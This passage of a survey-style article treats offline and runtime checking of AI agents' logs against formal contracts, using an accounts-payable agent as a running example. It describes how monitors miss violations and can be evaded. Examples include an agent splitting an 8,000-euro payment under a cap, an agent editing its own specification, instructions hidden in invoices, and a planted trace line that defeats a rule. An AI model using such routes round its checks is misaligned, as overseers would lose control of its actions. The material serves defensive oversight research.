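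Both requirements and prohibitions are checkable when the log contains fields that show whether the agent complied. In the accounts-payable contract, a program can check the goal "Write one memo per invoice" by counting, but no simple rule captures the prohibition "Write nothing misleading." The contract therefore doesn't support Tsai's (2026) argument, in *Boundary as an Execution-Time Primitive for AI-Assisted Software Development Governance*, that checkable boundaries come mainly from prohibitions because goals require interpretation.

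### Ways of fixing the domain in advance

Engineers of automated vehicles have long had to specify a system's operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, places, times of day and environmental conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so engineers describe the domain's boundaries and try to cover the essential scenarios within them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains to AI systems in general.

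Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define the domain as a certified subset of all possible world states, and they add access rules and social norms to the usual physical conditions. A monitor estimates the current state and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it lies in the subset. A separate "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's degree of autonomy, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. In their example, a care robot may not enter a room during a clinical procedure but may continue the rest of its round.

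An operational design domain limits the circumstances in which work is done, while most of the accounts-payable specification limits the actions. The parties could usefully add limits on circumstances. If the contract allowed drafts only while the supplier register was responding, the 1,900-euro draft after the failed lookup would clearly be out of domain, and confirming this would not require a copy of that day's register.

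Another approach starts from an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field of work, the processes they go through and the rules that apply to them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses this approach to build an architecture called Agentic Redux. A human expert writes the ontology. A language model then derives worker roles, each limited to the data its processes need, and invariants, statements that must always be true. In accounts payable, one role might write memos without seeing any bank details, and an invariant might be that the drafts for any one invoice total at most 5,000 euros.

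Agents in this architecture can only propose changes. A deterministic checklist, called a "meta-agent", computes the state that would result from a proposal and commits the change only if every invariant holds in that state. Sterling illustrates the need for this check with a budget of $100,000 and two agents that can spend $45,000 and $60,000 respectively. Either payment fits the budget, but the two together exceed it, and agents that see only their own data can make both.

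Sterling proves two theorems, which are narrower than his abstract's claim that executions are "semantically guaranteed to be correct". The first is that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every reachable state, whatever the agents propose. The second is that the log gains exactly one entry per decision, including the reason for any refusal, and that entries never change. A language model wrote most of the proof appendix, and Sterling caught errors in earlier versions, but the core of the first theorem is easy to follow because no new state takes effect unless it has passed the checklist.

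Neither theorem covers whether the invariants express the real policy, which Sterling puts out of scope. If someone types a limit of 50,000 instead of 5,000, the theorems still hold, but the system enforces the wrong limit. The theorems also assume that the surrounding software records outside events faithfully. In versions where a human supervisor can commit changes that break an invariant, the guarantee holds only if none of the supervisor's changes does so. Because a language model derives the invariants, the accuracy of the domain depends on a review like the one Sterling suggests, in which a person walks one case through its whole life cycle and looks for forbidden steps that no invariant blocks.

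A fixed list of rules may still leave it unclear whether a new subgoal belongs to the job, and agents that work for a long time keep setting themselves new ones. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, address this with a registered, finite set of effects. The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for, approves a root contract. It contains a set L of permitted sequences of effects, along with forbidden states, resource limits and outstanding obligations. To add a subgoal, the agent must submit the set K of all sequences of effects that the subgoal could lead to. If t is the sequence so far, the checker requires that

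K ⊆ K_parent ∩ {u : tu ∈ L}

where K_parent is what the parent goal still allows and tu is t followed by u. The subgoal must therefore refine the existing job and may not widen it. The checker also tests whether any sequence reaches a forbidden state, exceeds a resource limit or drops an obligation. Everything is finite, so it can go through all the cases and always stops. It answers "allow", "deny", "indeterminate" if it cannot settle the matter, or "reauthorize" if the policy or relevant facts have changed since the last approval.

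Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes the subgoal "pay the 8,000-euro invoice in two drafts". Each draft is a permitted effect on its own, but no permitted sequence contains both, so the checker denies the subgoal. The agent's written explanation cannot change this result, because free text cannot authorize an action in this scheme.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 cases in which the agent drifted from its task, each with a benign counterpart. The mechanism let no forbidden state through and completed all 48 benign cases. A simpler checker that looked only at sequences blocked every bad sequence, but it let operations through in 11 cases with other problems, such as resources or out-of-date approvals. These are good results for a setting where someone has already registered the effects. They don't show that anyone could do the same for an agent with a web browser, which can do far more things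 than an accounts-payable agent with five tools.

Song's Agentic Behavior Engineering uses behaviour contracts that combine code assertions with rubrics, graded by a calibrated model, for clauses that cannot be turned into code. A trace passes only if both parts pass, and the verdict can also be indeterminate. In Song's example of an agent that approves product reviews, code verifies that the agent has not altered the customer's text, while a rubric grades whether its reasons are faithful. For the accounts-payable agent, code would check the rules on tools, payments and memo length, and a model would grade only the memo's topic. A mistake about the topic would then not affect the verdict on any payment rule.

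Song also has engineers examine real records before anyone approves the contract, because a rule is useless if the data cannot support it. They might find that the supplier register returns the same blank answer for an unknown supplier and for a failed lookup. Song presents worked examples but no controlled experiment, so it is not yet known whether the method makes agents' behaviour easier to check in practice.

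### Can a language model tell which rules are checkable?

Before a contract can be split between code and a judge, someone has to decide which clauses code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests whether language models can do this sorting. It calls a condition "decidable" if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation, which is looser than the definition in the theory of computation. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" is decidable in this sense, while "the disclosure is adequate" requires interpretation. If a model wrongly labels a condition decidable, code will certify compliance that nobody has assessed. If it wrongly labels a condition undecidable, the only harm is an unnecessary call to a judge.

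Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled 832 predicates, each a single condition taken from a rule. The predicates came from the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (a body that regulates American brokers), the rules of a deployed credit agent, a synthetic set, and two benchmarks with obvious answers. The models produced about 22,000 labels across several versions of the instructions and some rewordings.

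The models agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 regulatory predicates as checkable, while Llama labelled 145. Of the credit agent's 73 predicates, GPT-4o labelled more as checkable than Llama did, 62 against 48. GPT-4o wrongly labelled 1% of the judgement questions in the regulations as checkable, but 71% of those in the agent's rules, so a company could not simply pick the most cautious model. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they mention fields such as "customer_consent_logged".

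More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often without making them reliable. The share of EU AI Act predicates on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory predicates where the new instructions produced unanimity, the shared label was right only 57.7% of the time, while labeling all of them checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

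Rhodes then tried to test the labels by building the checks. For each of 173 predicates from the EU AI Act, he generated the check it implied and compared its verdicts with those of a reference judge, another language model. A gate admitted a predicate only if the check and the judge agreed on every calibration case. It admitted 43 predicates, of which 34 (79.1%) were truly checkable. His figures imply that about 67% of all 173 were checkable, so the gate seemed to help.

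Most of that gain came from 38 predicates on which the judge always gave the same verdict. A check that always returns that verdict can agree with the judge perfectly without testing anything. The gate admitted 16 of the 38, and all 16 were checkable, but so were most of the 38. Of the 135 predicates whose verdicts varied, 62.2% were checkable. The gate admitted 27 of these, of which 18 (66.7%) were checkable, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. With only 27 cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 47.8% to 81.4%, which includes the base rate of 62.2%, so the gate may have added nothing. Agreement with a judge shows that code can reproduce the judge's answers, including any mistakes the judge shares with the models that labelled the predicates.

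Rhodes therefore replaced agreement with an intervention test, which asks no model whether a predicate is checkable. A model may still extract facts from the record, but the resulting check has to satisfy four conditions:

- It does not simply pass the whole question to the model that extracts the facts.
- It reads fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its verdict changes when someone changes a relevant field.
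- Its verdict stays the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

The second condition rules out a check that reads "customer_consent_logged", because the credit agent fills in that field itself and the check would only confirm what the agent reported.

Using 36 synthetic records, the intervention test admitted 20 of the credit agent's 73 predicates, and 17 of those were truly checkable (85.0%). Unanimous agreement among the four models admitted 41, of which 34 were truly checkable (82.9%). The intervention test rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had unanimously got wrong, but its precision was barely higher and it admitted about half as many predicates. Rhodes reports that it did not meet his aim of beating unanimity at similar coverage. A check can also satisfy all four conditions and still test only part of a rule. For example, one of the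 agent's obligations contained three duties, and the generated check covered only one.

The evidence has some weaknesses. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, although the models disagreed about as much on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted by hand. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, but he tested no recent frontier reasoning model. His setting is also harder than a contract's, because he envisions agents that must sort thousands of outside rules while they work. The parties to the accounts-payable contract can sort its six lines once, by hand, before the agent starts.

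### Domains drawn too loosely or too tightly

A loose specification allows work that the parties meant to exclude, as the accounts-payable specification would without its sixth line. Real access policies fail this way too. *Reparo* (2026) describes a 2023 incident in which Microsoft researchers meant to share a single dataset but exposed 38 terabytes of data by attaching an overly broad access token to a download link.

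Automatic translation tends to loosen rules by dropping conditions and prohibitions. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model turn 372 access rules from ordinary English into code. Phrases such as "for their team" disappeared, and "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. When a rule forbade something, the code often contained no active prohibition. With a single prompt, the model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong, and only 15.3% of all its translations passed every test. Breaking each rule into parts and validating them raised the pass rate to 50.3% and cut the errors in prohibitions to 12.5%. The percentages for prohibitions could come from as few as eight rules, so they are rough. The tests also check only the behavior they expect, which may differ from what the rule's writer meant. In the accounts-payable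 contract, the phrase most at risk of being dropped is "at that moment" in the fourth line. A translation without it would accept a payee who joined the register a week after the payment.

Software can catch some of these errors. The pipeline in Mondl and colleagues' paper rejects rules that contradict one another and vacuous rules, which make no difference to any decision. Ray proved that for suitably restricted rule languages, a program can always determine whether a rule could ever be broken. But no such analysis can detect the mistyped limit of 50,000 euros, because it creates no inconsistency.

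A specification that is too tight flags legitimate work. The accounts-payable agent must name a matching purchase order in every draft, but companies rarely issue purchase orders for electricity. The agent would therefore leave its domain each month when it prepared the electricity payment, even though the office wants it to do this.

Mondl and colleagues' results may contain a larger example. They translated a hospital policy of 88 rules, 23 of which Hong and colleagues had earlier coded by hand, and replayed runs of a medical-records agent through the translated rules. On non-adversarial tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write anything. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broader coverage, since the policy does require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. But the agents in the replayed runs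 had no chance to adapt, and the study did not measure whether they could still do their jobs under the new rules. The 98% block rate could therefore mean that the rules are thorough or that they forbid legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch the protection off when policies are too narrow. An offline check doesn't block anything, but reviewers may well stop reading its flags if it flags the electricity bill every month.

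### Who approves the translation

No program can certify that a translation from contract text to formal rules is faithful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets the natural standard that the text and the rules should give the same decision in every situation that can arise. Ambiguity in the text makes this impossible to check directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests a partial test, which checks that each requirement has at least one formal rule representing it. This would reveal a clause with no rule, but not a rule that omits one of its clause's conditions.

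Someone with authority over the job must therefore make the decision. Zhu and Wang require the principal, or a policy service that the principal trusts, to approve the structured contract. Song has the business owner approve the intended behaviour, with help from experts in the field, while an engineer helps write the evidence requirements. In accounts payable, the head of finance can say whether electricity bills belong to the job, and an engineer can say whether the log records enough to check them. The head of finance should see the rules applied to concrete cases such as the electricity bill, since few people would spot the problem in the formula.

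The agent must not approve the translation, because an agent that can change its specification can bring any action into its domain. After editing the supplier register, it could add "edit supplier register" to the permitted tools, and the check would pass. This could happen without any intention to deceive, since an invoice might contain hidden instructions to widen the rules, or the agent might treat a failing rule as an obstacle to finishing the task. Song likewise bars software that automatically improves agents from changing the acceptance criteria it is scored against.

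Agents can still help draft rules, and they often know details that the contract's authors do not, such as which command runs a project's tests. ActPlane lets an agent add rules for itself while it works, but not weaken any rule that was in force before it started. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a permission system that uses a logic solver to check whether a proposed change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Progent applies narrowing changes automatically but requires separate approval for widening ones.

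Even narrowing the specification can distort a check on a finished record. If the accounts-payable agent forbids itself to write memos, it gains no new powers but can no longer do what the fifth line requires. The check should therefore use the version that the head of finance approved before the work began.

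## How does an offline check run over a record of the agent's work?

An offline check reads the log of a finished job from start to end and tracks a few facts, such as how much the agent has drafted for each invoice. After each event, it tests those facts against the rules. This is simple and fast, but getting a complete log and turning it into the right events is harder.

### The procedure and its cost

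The check has five steps.

1. Collect the trace. Software outside the agent records each tool call with its arguments, result and time. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logs of isolated calls from logs that link all the calls of one run. A check can add up the drafts for an invoice only if the log links them.
2. Extract typed events. One log entry may show a file being read through a shell command and another through a dedicated tool, but both should become the event "open file".
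3. Normalise names and paths, so that each tool, file and supplier has exactly one name. For example, the path "Incoming/../Payroll/may.xlsx" begins with the permitted folder but leads to the payroll folder, because ".." means "go up one level".
4. Feed each event to every rule. A rule can be a finite automaton with some counters attached, or a formula for a solver.
5. Return the verdict, with each offending event and the rule it broke.

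With automata, steps 2 to 5 look like this:

```
check(log, rules):
    findings = []
    for each record in log, in order:
        event = normalise(extract(record))
        for each rule in rules:
            result = rule.step(event)      # updates the rule's stored state
            if result is "violated" or "unknown":
                add (result, event, rule) to findings
    for each rule with an unmet duty:      # e.g. a memo never written
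        add ("violated", end of log, rule) to findings
    if findings contains "violated": return "out of domain", findings
    if findings contains "unknown":  return "indeterminate", findings
    return "in domain", findings
```

For n events and m rules, the loop takes n × m steps, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the log. Each step is short, because a rule updates a stored total instead of adding up the whole log again. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that ContrAgent took a median of 0.59 milliseconds per tool call to evaluate 43 contracts on a laptop. At that speed, a log of 10,000 calls would take about six seconds.

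### A worked example with six events

Suppose one file in "Incoming" holds two invoices. Invoice 2050 is for 8,000 euros from supplier 131, and invoice 2051 is for 1,900 euros from supplier 207. To keep the example small, the monitor checks only the permitted tools and folder, the 5,000-euro cap, and whether each payee is on the supplier register. The parties have agreed to accept a successful lookup in the same run as evidence that a payee is registered.

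The monitor stores the total drafted for each invoice and each supplier's status, which is "unknown" until a lookup succeeds or returns "no such supplier".

| Event | Total drafted (euros) | Supplier status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file in "Incoming" | None | None | OK |
| 2. Look up supplier 131: found | None | 131: registered | OK |
| 3. Draft 4,000 euros to 131 for invoice 2050 | 2050: 4,000 | 131: registered | OK |
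| 4. Draft 4,000 euros to 131 for invoice 2050 | 2050: 8,000 | 131: registered | Violates line 3 (cap) |
| 5. Look up supplier 207: timed out | 2050: 8,000 | 131: registered; 207: unknown | OK |
| 6. Draft 1,900 euros to 207 for invoice 2051 | 2050: 8,000; 2051: 1,900 | 131: registered; 207: unknown | Unknown under line 4 (payee) |

Event 6 uses a permitted tool and stays under the cap, but the log doesn't show whether supplier 207 was registered. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) provides a formal basis for this third result by allowing each basic statement to be true, false or unknown in a given log.

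The verdict on the whole trace is "out of domain". The report names event 4 and the third line of the specification, and lists event 6 as unresolved. Without event 4, the verdict would be "indeterminate". *Operational Identity* (2026) warns against reporting an indeterminate result as conformance, because a system that nobody can examine would then look compliant.

### Automata, solvers and proofs

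Each contract in ContrAgent consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For the accounts-payable agent, the assumption might be that the supplier register responds to every lookup, and the guarantee that the agent drafts payments only to suppliers it has found there. ContrAgent compiles each of these into a finite automaton. At every event, it evaluates a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent called "draft payment" and whether the invoice's total is at most 5,000 euros. The answers determine each automaton's next state. Counters outside the automata hold the totals, because the automata would otherwise need a separate state for every possible amount. A duty such as writing a memo stays pending until the agent fulfils it, and becomes a violation if the run ends first.

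If an assumption fails, ContrAgent's final verdict is an environment failure, and the agent is excused from that contract's guarantee for the entire run. The parties therefore need to keep assumptions narrow. If one contract assumed a working register and also guaranteed the 5,000-euro cap, the time-out in event 5 would excuse the agent from the cap, even though it had already drafted 8,000 euros. Putting the cap in its own contract, with no assumption, avoids this.

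Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. Their system, VIGIL, turns the trace into a list of facts about what happened and in what order. It then asks the solver, one rule at a time, whether the facts are compatible with the rule. Suppose the rule is that every draft needs an earlier successful lookup of the same supplier. For each event e, this becomes

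draft(e) ⇒ there is an earlier event e′ with lookup(e′), succeeded(e′) and supplier(e′) = payee(e)

The payee at event 6 is supplier 207, but the lookup in event 2 was for supplier 131 and the one in event 5 failed, so the facts contradict the formula. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts. Here that set contains only the condition for event 6, which is how VIGIL identifies the offending event. VIGIL's language has ready-made forms for common rules, including "never A", "A only after B" and "every A needs a later B". The formula for "A only after B" compares each event with all the earlier ones, so it can grow with the square of the trace's length. An automaton avoids this by storing which suppliers the agent has already found.

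VIGIL assumes a closed world, in which anything missing from the trace did not happen, so its verdicts are only "safe" or "unsafe". This works for checking whether the agent looked up the supplier first, but not for checking whether supplier 207 was registered, since a failed lookup is no evidence either way. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite assumption in a system that checks a language model's text against experts' rules. A language model extracts the facts, and each statement can be true, false or unknown. In one example, a train passenger's chewing gum lands on a stranger's shirt, and whether the stranger is also chewing gum counts as unknown.

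After VIGIL extracts a run's events, it also has a language model translate the written policy into rules, using only the actions and names that occurred in that run. Two runs under the same contract could therefore be checked against different rules. A domain check could avoid this by giving the solver the same translation for every run, the one that the head of finance approved before the work began.

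David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a guarantee that holds whatever model drives the agent. Their main example is an agent that a client has hired to look for security flaws in its websites. An event is admissible if it passes five tests:

- Its target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of action.
- The contract does not separately forbid it.
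- The running total for each budget, including this event, stays within its limit.
- Any information that the event is recorded as disclosing goes to a permitted recipient.

Suppose the contract permits read-only requests to subdomains of example.com. The agent requests a page from api.example.com, and the reply redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The original request is admissible, but following the redirect is not, because admin.example-corp.com is not a subdomain of example.com.

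If a monitor applies these tests to every proposed event and lets only admissible events through, the resulting trace always satisfies the contract. The proof of this theorem is by induction. An empty trace satisfies the contract, and each event added to the trace has already passed the tests against everything before it. The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its actions, so the theorem also covers a model that an attacker has hijacked. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

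The guarantee assumes that the surrounding software sends every relevant effect to the monitor before it happens, and that extraction describes each effect correctly. It also depends on blocking, so it doesn't apply to an offline check, which can't stop anything. An offline check can still run the same tests, which always end. If a trace breaks the contract, the first event that fails is evidence anyone can inspect. If the check keeps running totals, testing one event takes time proportional to the number of budgets plus the number of disclosures the event makes. If it has to add up the budgets again each time, the time per event also grows with the length of the trace. David and colleagues report no experiments, so there are no detection or false-alarm rates for their system.

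### Detection, false alarms and speed

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports results on two labelled collections of recorded runs, SOPBench and R-Judge. In SOPBench, customer-service agents have to follow written procedures. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, which they labelled by hand. The agents in these runs used "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that come with rules for their use.

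*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed runs from the AgentDojo test suite through MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about order and time. Each of the paper's five rules required approval before one type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

| System and test | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent on SOPBench | 75.1% of 5,435 | Below 1% for 19 of 23 models, at most 4.5% |
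| ContrAgent on R-Judge | 87.0% of 301 | About 3% of 270 |
| VIGIL on runs with skills | 69 of 72 (95.8%) | 8 of 80 (10.0%) |
| MonPoly on AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because each test defines a violation differently. MonPoly's false alarms, for example, come mostly from missing data in the logs. Its rule language can express a check for approval, but AgentDojo's traces don't record approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

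VIGIL's result is impressive, particularly since a language-model judge reading the same traces caught only 48 of the 72 violations and raised five false alarms. However, Li, Chen and colleagues left out runs where the specification was ambiguous or the trace lacked the evidence needed to judge compliance. A real month of accounts-payable work would include such cases, as the 1,900-euro draft shows. The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. They confirmed violations in 34 of the 44 runs it flagged, but did not report how many it missed.

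ContrAgent also checked 4,464 recorded customer-service runs from another test suite, τ²-bench, against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks correctly on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it broke at least one rule in each of those tasks. Almost all of this effect came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rose to between 19% and 59%. A violation rate therefore means little without a list of the rules the agent broke.

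VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per trace on average. The language model took 4.05 seconds of this to translate the policy, and the solver took 0.27 seconds, so translating the contract once in advance would avoid most of the time per trace.

### The same rules online and offline

A rule's state depends only on the events so far, so replaying a log gives the same result after each event as a live monitor would have. Other frameworks also rely on this, such as *AgentLTL* (2026), which uses one specification language both to score finished traces and to enforce rules during a run.

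The final verdict can still differ from the live one. In ContrAgent, the two are certain to agree only if the contract's assumption holds over the whole trace and its guarantee is a safety property in Schneider's sense. The badly drafted contract, for example, assumed a working register and also guaranteed the cap. Under that contract, a live monitor would have blocked event 4 because the register had not yet failed, but the offline check would not count it as a violation because of the later time-out. The verdicts can also differ on the duty to write a memo, which isn't a safety property.

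A live monitor also changes which later actions are allowed. ContrAgent would reject the second draft of 4,000 euros and leave the total at 4,000, so the agent could still draft another 1,000 euros for that invoice. In the finished log, both drafts count, so the total is 8,000 and any further draft for the invoice is another violation.

The main reason to run a monitor live is to prevent violations. On 280 SOPBench tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests blocked from 32% to 98%. The agent still completed 90% of permitted tasks, compared with 91% without the monitor. When a second language model judged every call instead, it also blocked 98% of forbidden requests, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, and the second model added 1.34 seconds.

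These live results are hard to reconcile with the recorded runs of the same model, where the same contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 violations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* attributes the misses in recorded runs to rules that the contracts don't cover, but this doesn't explain why the live results were so much better. The lower figure is more relevant to an offline check.

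*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an offline check, unlike a live monitor, can take into account what the agent did after an action. But it can report a successful attack only after the harm is done. In Kekatos and colleagues' replay, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. A live monitor could have intervened in all of these cases, although a replay can't show what the agent would have done next.

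### When the events don't match the work

Let w be everything the agent did, L(w) the log of it, X the extraction step and D the rules. The check computes

verdict = D(X(L(w)))

The proofs and complexity bounds concern D, so they cover the extracted events but not whether those events match the world. In practice D seems to be the most reliable part. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, two other established monitors and their own reference program on 483 recorded attacks, and all four flagged the same 347. They agreed because they checked the same extracted events, so any mistake in those events would have affected all four.

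A log of tool calls records that the agent ran a script, but not what the script did. This caused one of VIGIL's misses. The policy required an integrity check on an archive before the agent deleted the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and deleted the original straight away, so neither action appeared in the trace as a separate event.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by monitoring the operating system, as ActPlane does. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and logs every file and network address used by the agent or any program it starts. Logging did not significantly affect running time. In tasks where all three attempts passed the usual tests, AgentSpy found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases.

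A system-level log is also incomplete. It can show that a script opened the payroll file, but not which invoice a payment was for. David and colleagues give the example of encrypted web traffic, where the operating system cannot tell a request that reads a page from one that submits data. Software has to record the difference before the request is encrypted. A check on the accounts-payable agent would therefore need logs from both the payment tool and the operating system, unless the agent could not run scripts.

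**Incomplete collection.** A log may be missing entries even when every action passes through a logged tool. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) requires a verifier to establish that its evidence is complete before it issues a definite verdict. Some rules don't need a requirement this strict. If the log of the six events had lost one entry, the violation at event 4 would stand, because a missing draft could only raise the total. But under the rule that every draft needs an earlier successful lookup, event 6 would no longer be a definite violation, because the lost entry might be a second lookup that succeeded.

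If a log may have gaps, the check should therefore return "unknown" for any finding that depends on something not having happened, including the unmet duties at the end of the pseudocode. It also cannot return "in domain", because a missing entry might record a violation. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) has a useful middle category, "conditionally compliant", for a trace that would comply if certain missing events had taken place. For event 6, the condition would be a successful lookup of supplier 207, which someone could look for in the register's own log.

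Finding the gaps requires evidence from outside the log. If entries are numbered consecutively, a missing number can reveal a lost entry. Comparing the log with the payment system's own list of drafts can reveal a draft that nobody recorded. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) include such evidence in HarnessAudit, a framework that evaluates agents only after a run has ended. It collects logs through channels that the agents cannot manipulate and takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. Comparing two snapshots of the supplier register would reveal an edit missing from the tool log, though not necessarily who made it.

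Events can be extracted incorrectly even from a complete log. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching tool names for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". This also matched unrelated tools for Slack, a messaging service, so the monitor treated them as approvals. Other errors misclassified read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%, without any change to the rules or the monitor.

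Li, Chen and colleagues measured how much extraction matters by removing the step that identifies each command's arguments, such as the file it affects. VIGIL's detection rate fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, whereas a less careful translation of the policy lowered it only to 90.3%.

An attacker can also exploit extraction. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule about where the details of a payment came from. An attacker who planted one line of text in the trace could defeat a simple version of the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms. For the accounts-payable agent, this means the status "registered" should come only from the register's reply, never from a statement in an invoice that its sender is registered.

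David and colleagues deliberately leave the content of messages and files out of their event model, so a permitted action can carry forbidden information. Likewise, the accounts-payable agent's event "write memo; invoice 2050; 90 words" looks the same whether the memo describes a furniture delivery or lists the staff's salaries.

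## Can membership be checked when the output is free text?

The fifth line of the accounts-payable specification requires a memo to be about its invoice, but no explicit rule settles whether it is. A program can check this only by measuring a substitute for the topic. Some substitutes are good enough to be useful, but none is as reliable as a rule about payments.

### Why a memo has no field called "topic"

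The payment system requires every draft payment to have an amount, but the log records a memo as plain text, so a reader has to infer its topic from the words and the invoice. A "topic" field that the agent filled in itself would be no better evidence than the credit agent's "customer_consent_logged".

A text can also fall outside the domain without being false or harmful. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant in a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, the answer may breach regulations or professional norms even if it is technically correct. A harmful-content filter or a fact-checker could easily pass such an answer, so the check has to compare the text with the contract.

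A memo on invoice 2050 might describe a different invoice from the same supplier, or describe the right one and then add a sentence about staff salaries. Four kinds of check are common.

| Method | What goes in | Score | How someone sets the threshold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary rule | The text and a word list | Number of listed words present | By hand | Passes a text that has the right words but discusses something else |
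| Embedding distance | The text and some reference texts | Average similarity | By trial on examples | Confuses texts about similar things |
| Trained classifier | The text, sometimes with the specification | Estimated probability of being out of domain | By weighing misses against false alarms | Does worse on texts unlike its training data |
| Language-model judge | The text, the specification and sometimes the trace | A label or a grade | Through the instructions, or a cut-off on the grade | Guesses where the specification is silent |

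### Measuring distance from reference texts

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a memo m and reference texts r₁, …, rₖ, with v(·) as the vector of a text, the score is

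s(m) = (1/k) Σⱼ cos(v(m), v(rⱼ))

and the check flags the memo if s(m) falls below a threshold θ.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that works this way. It searches a set of railway documents for relevant passages and rejects a question whose average similarity to them is below 0.3. After drafting an answer, it rejects the draft if its average similarity is below 0.5. No contract mentions such numbers. They suit one embedding model and one set of documents, so engineers may have to change them when either changes.

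Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested the method on 17,201 synthetic pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's instructions and a user's request. Cosine similarity caught only 42% of the off-topic requests, although 97% of its flags were correct. The low detection rate was partly due to the threshold. Given one random off-topic request and one random on-topic request, the off-topic one had the lower similarity about 89% of the time, so a stricter threshold would have caught more off-topic requests but also produced more false alarms. Comparing each request with three on-topic and three off-topic examples raised the detection rate from 42% to 63%.

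Changing the threshold wouldn't help distinguish memos about two invoices from the same furniture supplier. The memos would be nearly identical apart from a number, so one about the wrong invoice would score well. A legitimate memo about an unusual tax correction might score badly because it resembles none of the reference memos.

A company may also have no examples of out-of-domain memos to calibrate on. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a gate that needs only in-domain data, and recommends calibrating its threshold on representative traffic. It warns that false rejections may be more common for some topics or groups of users. The accounts-payable office could use in-domain memos alone to choose a threshold that flags, say, 2% of them, but it would not know how many out-of-domain memos the check lets through.

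### Classifiers trained on examples

Chua and colleagues wanted a classifier that would be ready before a chatbot had any users, when there are no real conversations to train on. They described the problem to GPT-4o, which wrote more than two million pairs of instructions and requests, half on topic and half off topic. They then trained two small classifiers on a subset of the pairs. Each takes a chatbot's instructions and a user's request, and returns the probability that the request is off topic for those instructions. The developer sets a threshold for this probability according to how much risk the application can tolerate. Because the instructions are an input, the same classifier can be applied to a new chatbot without retraining.

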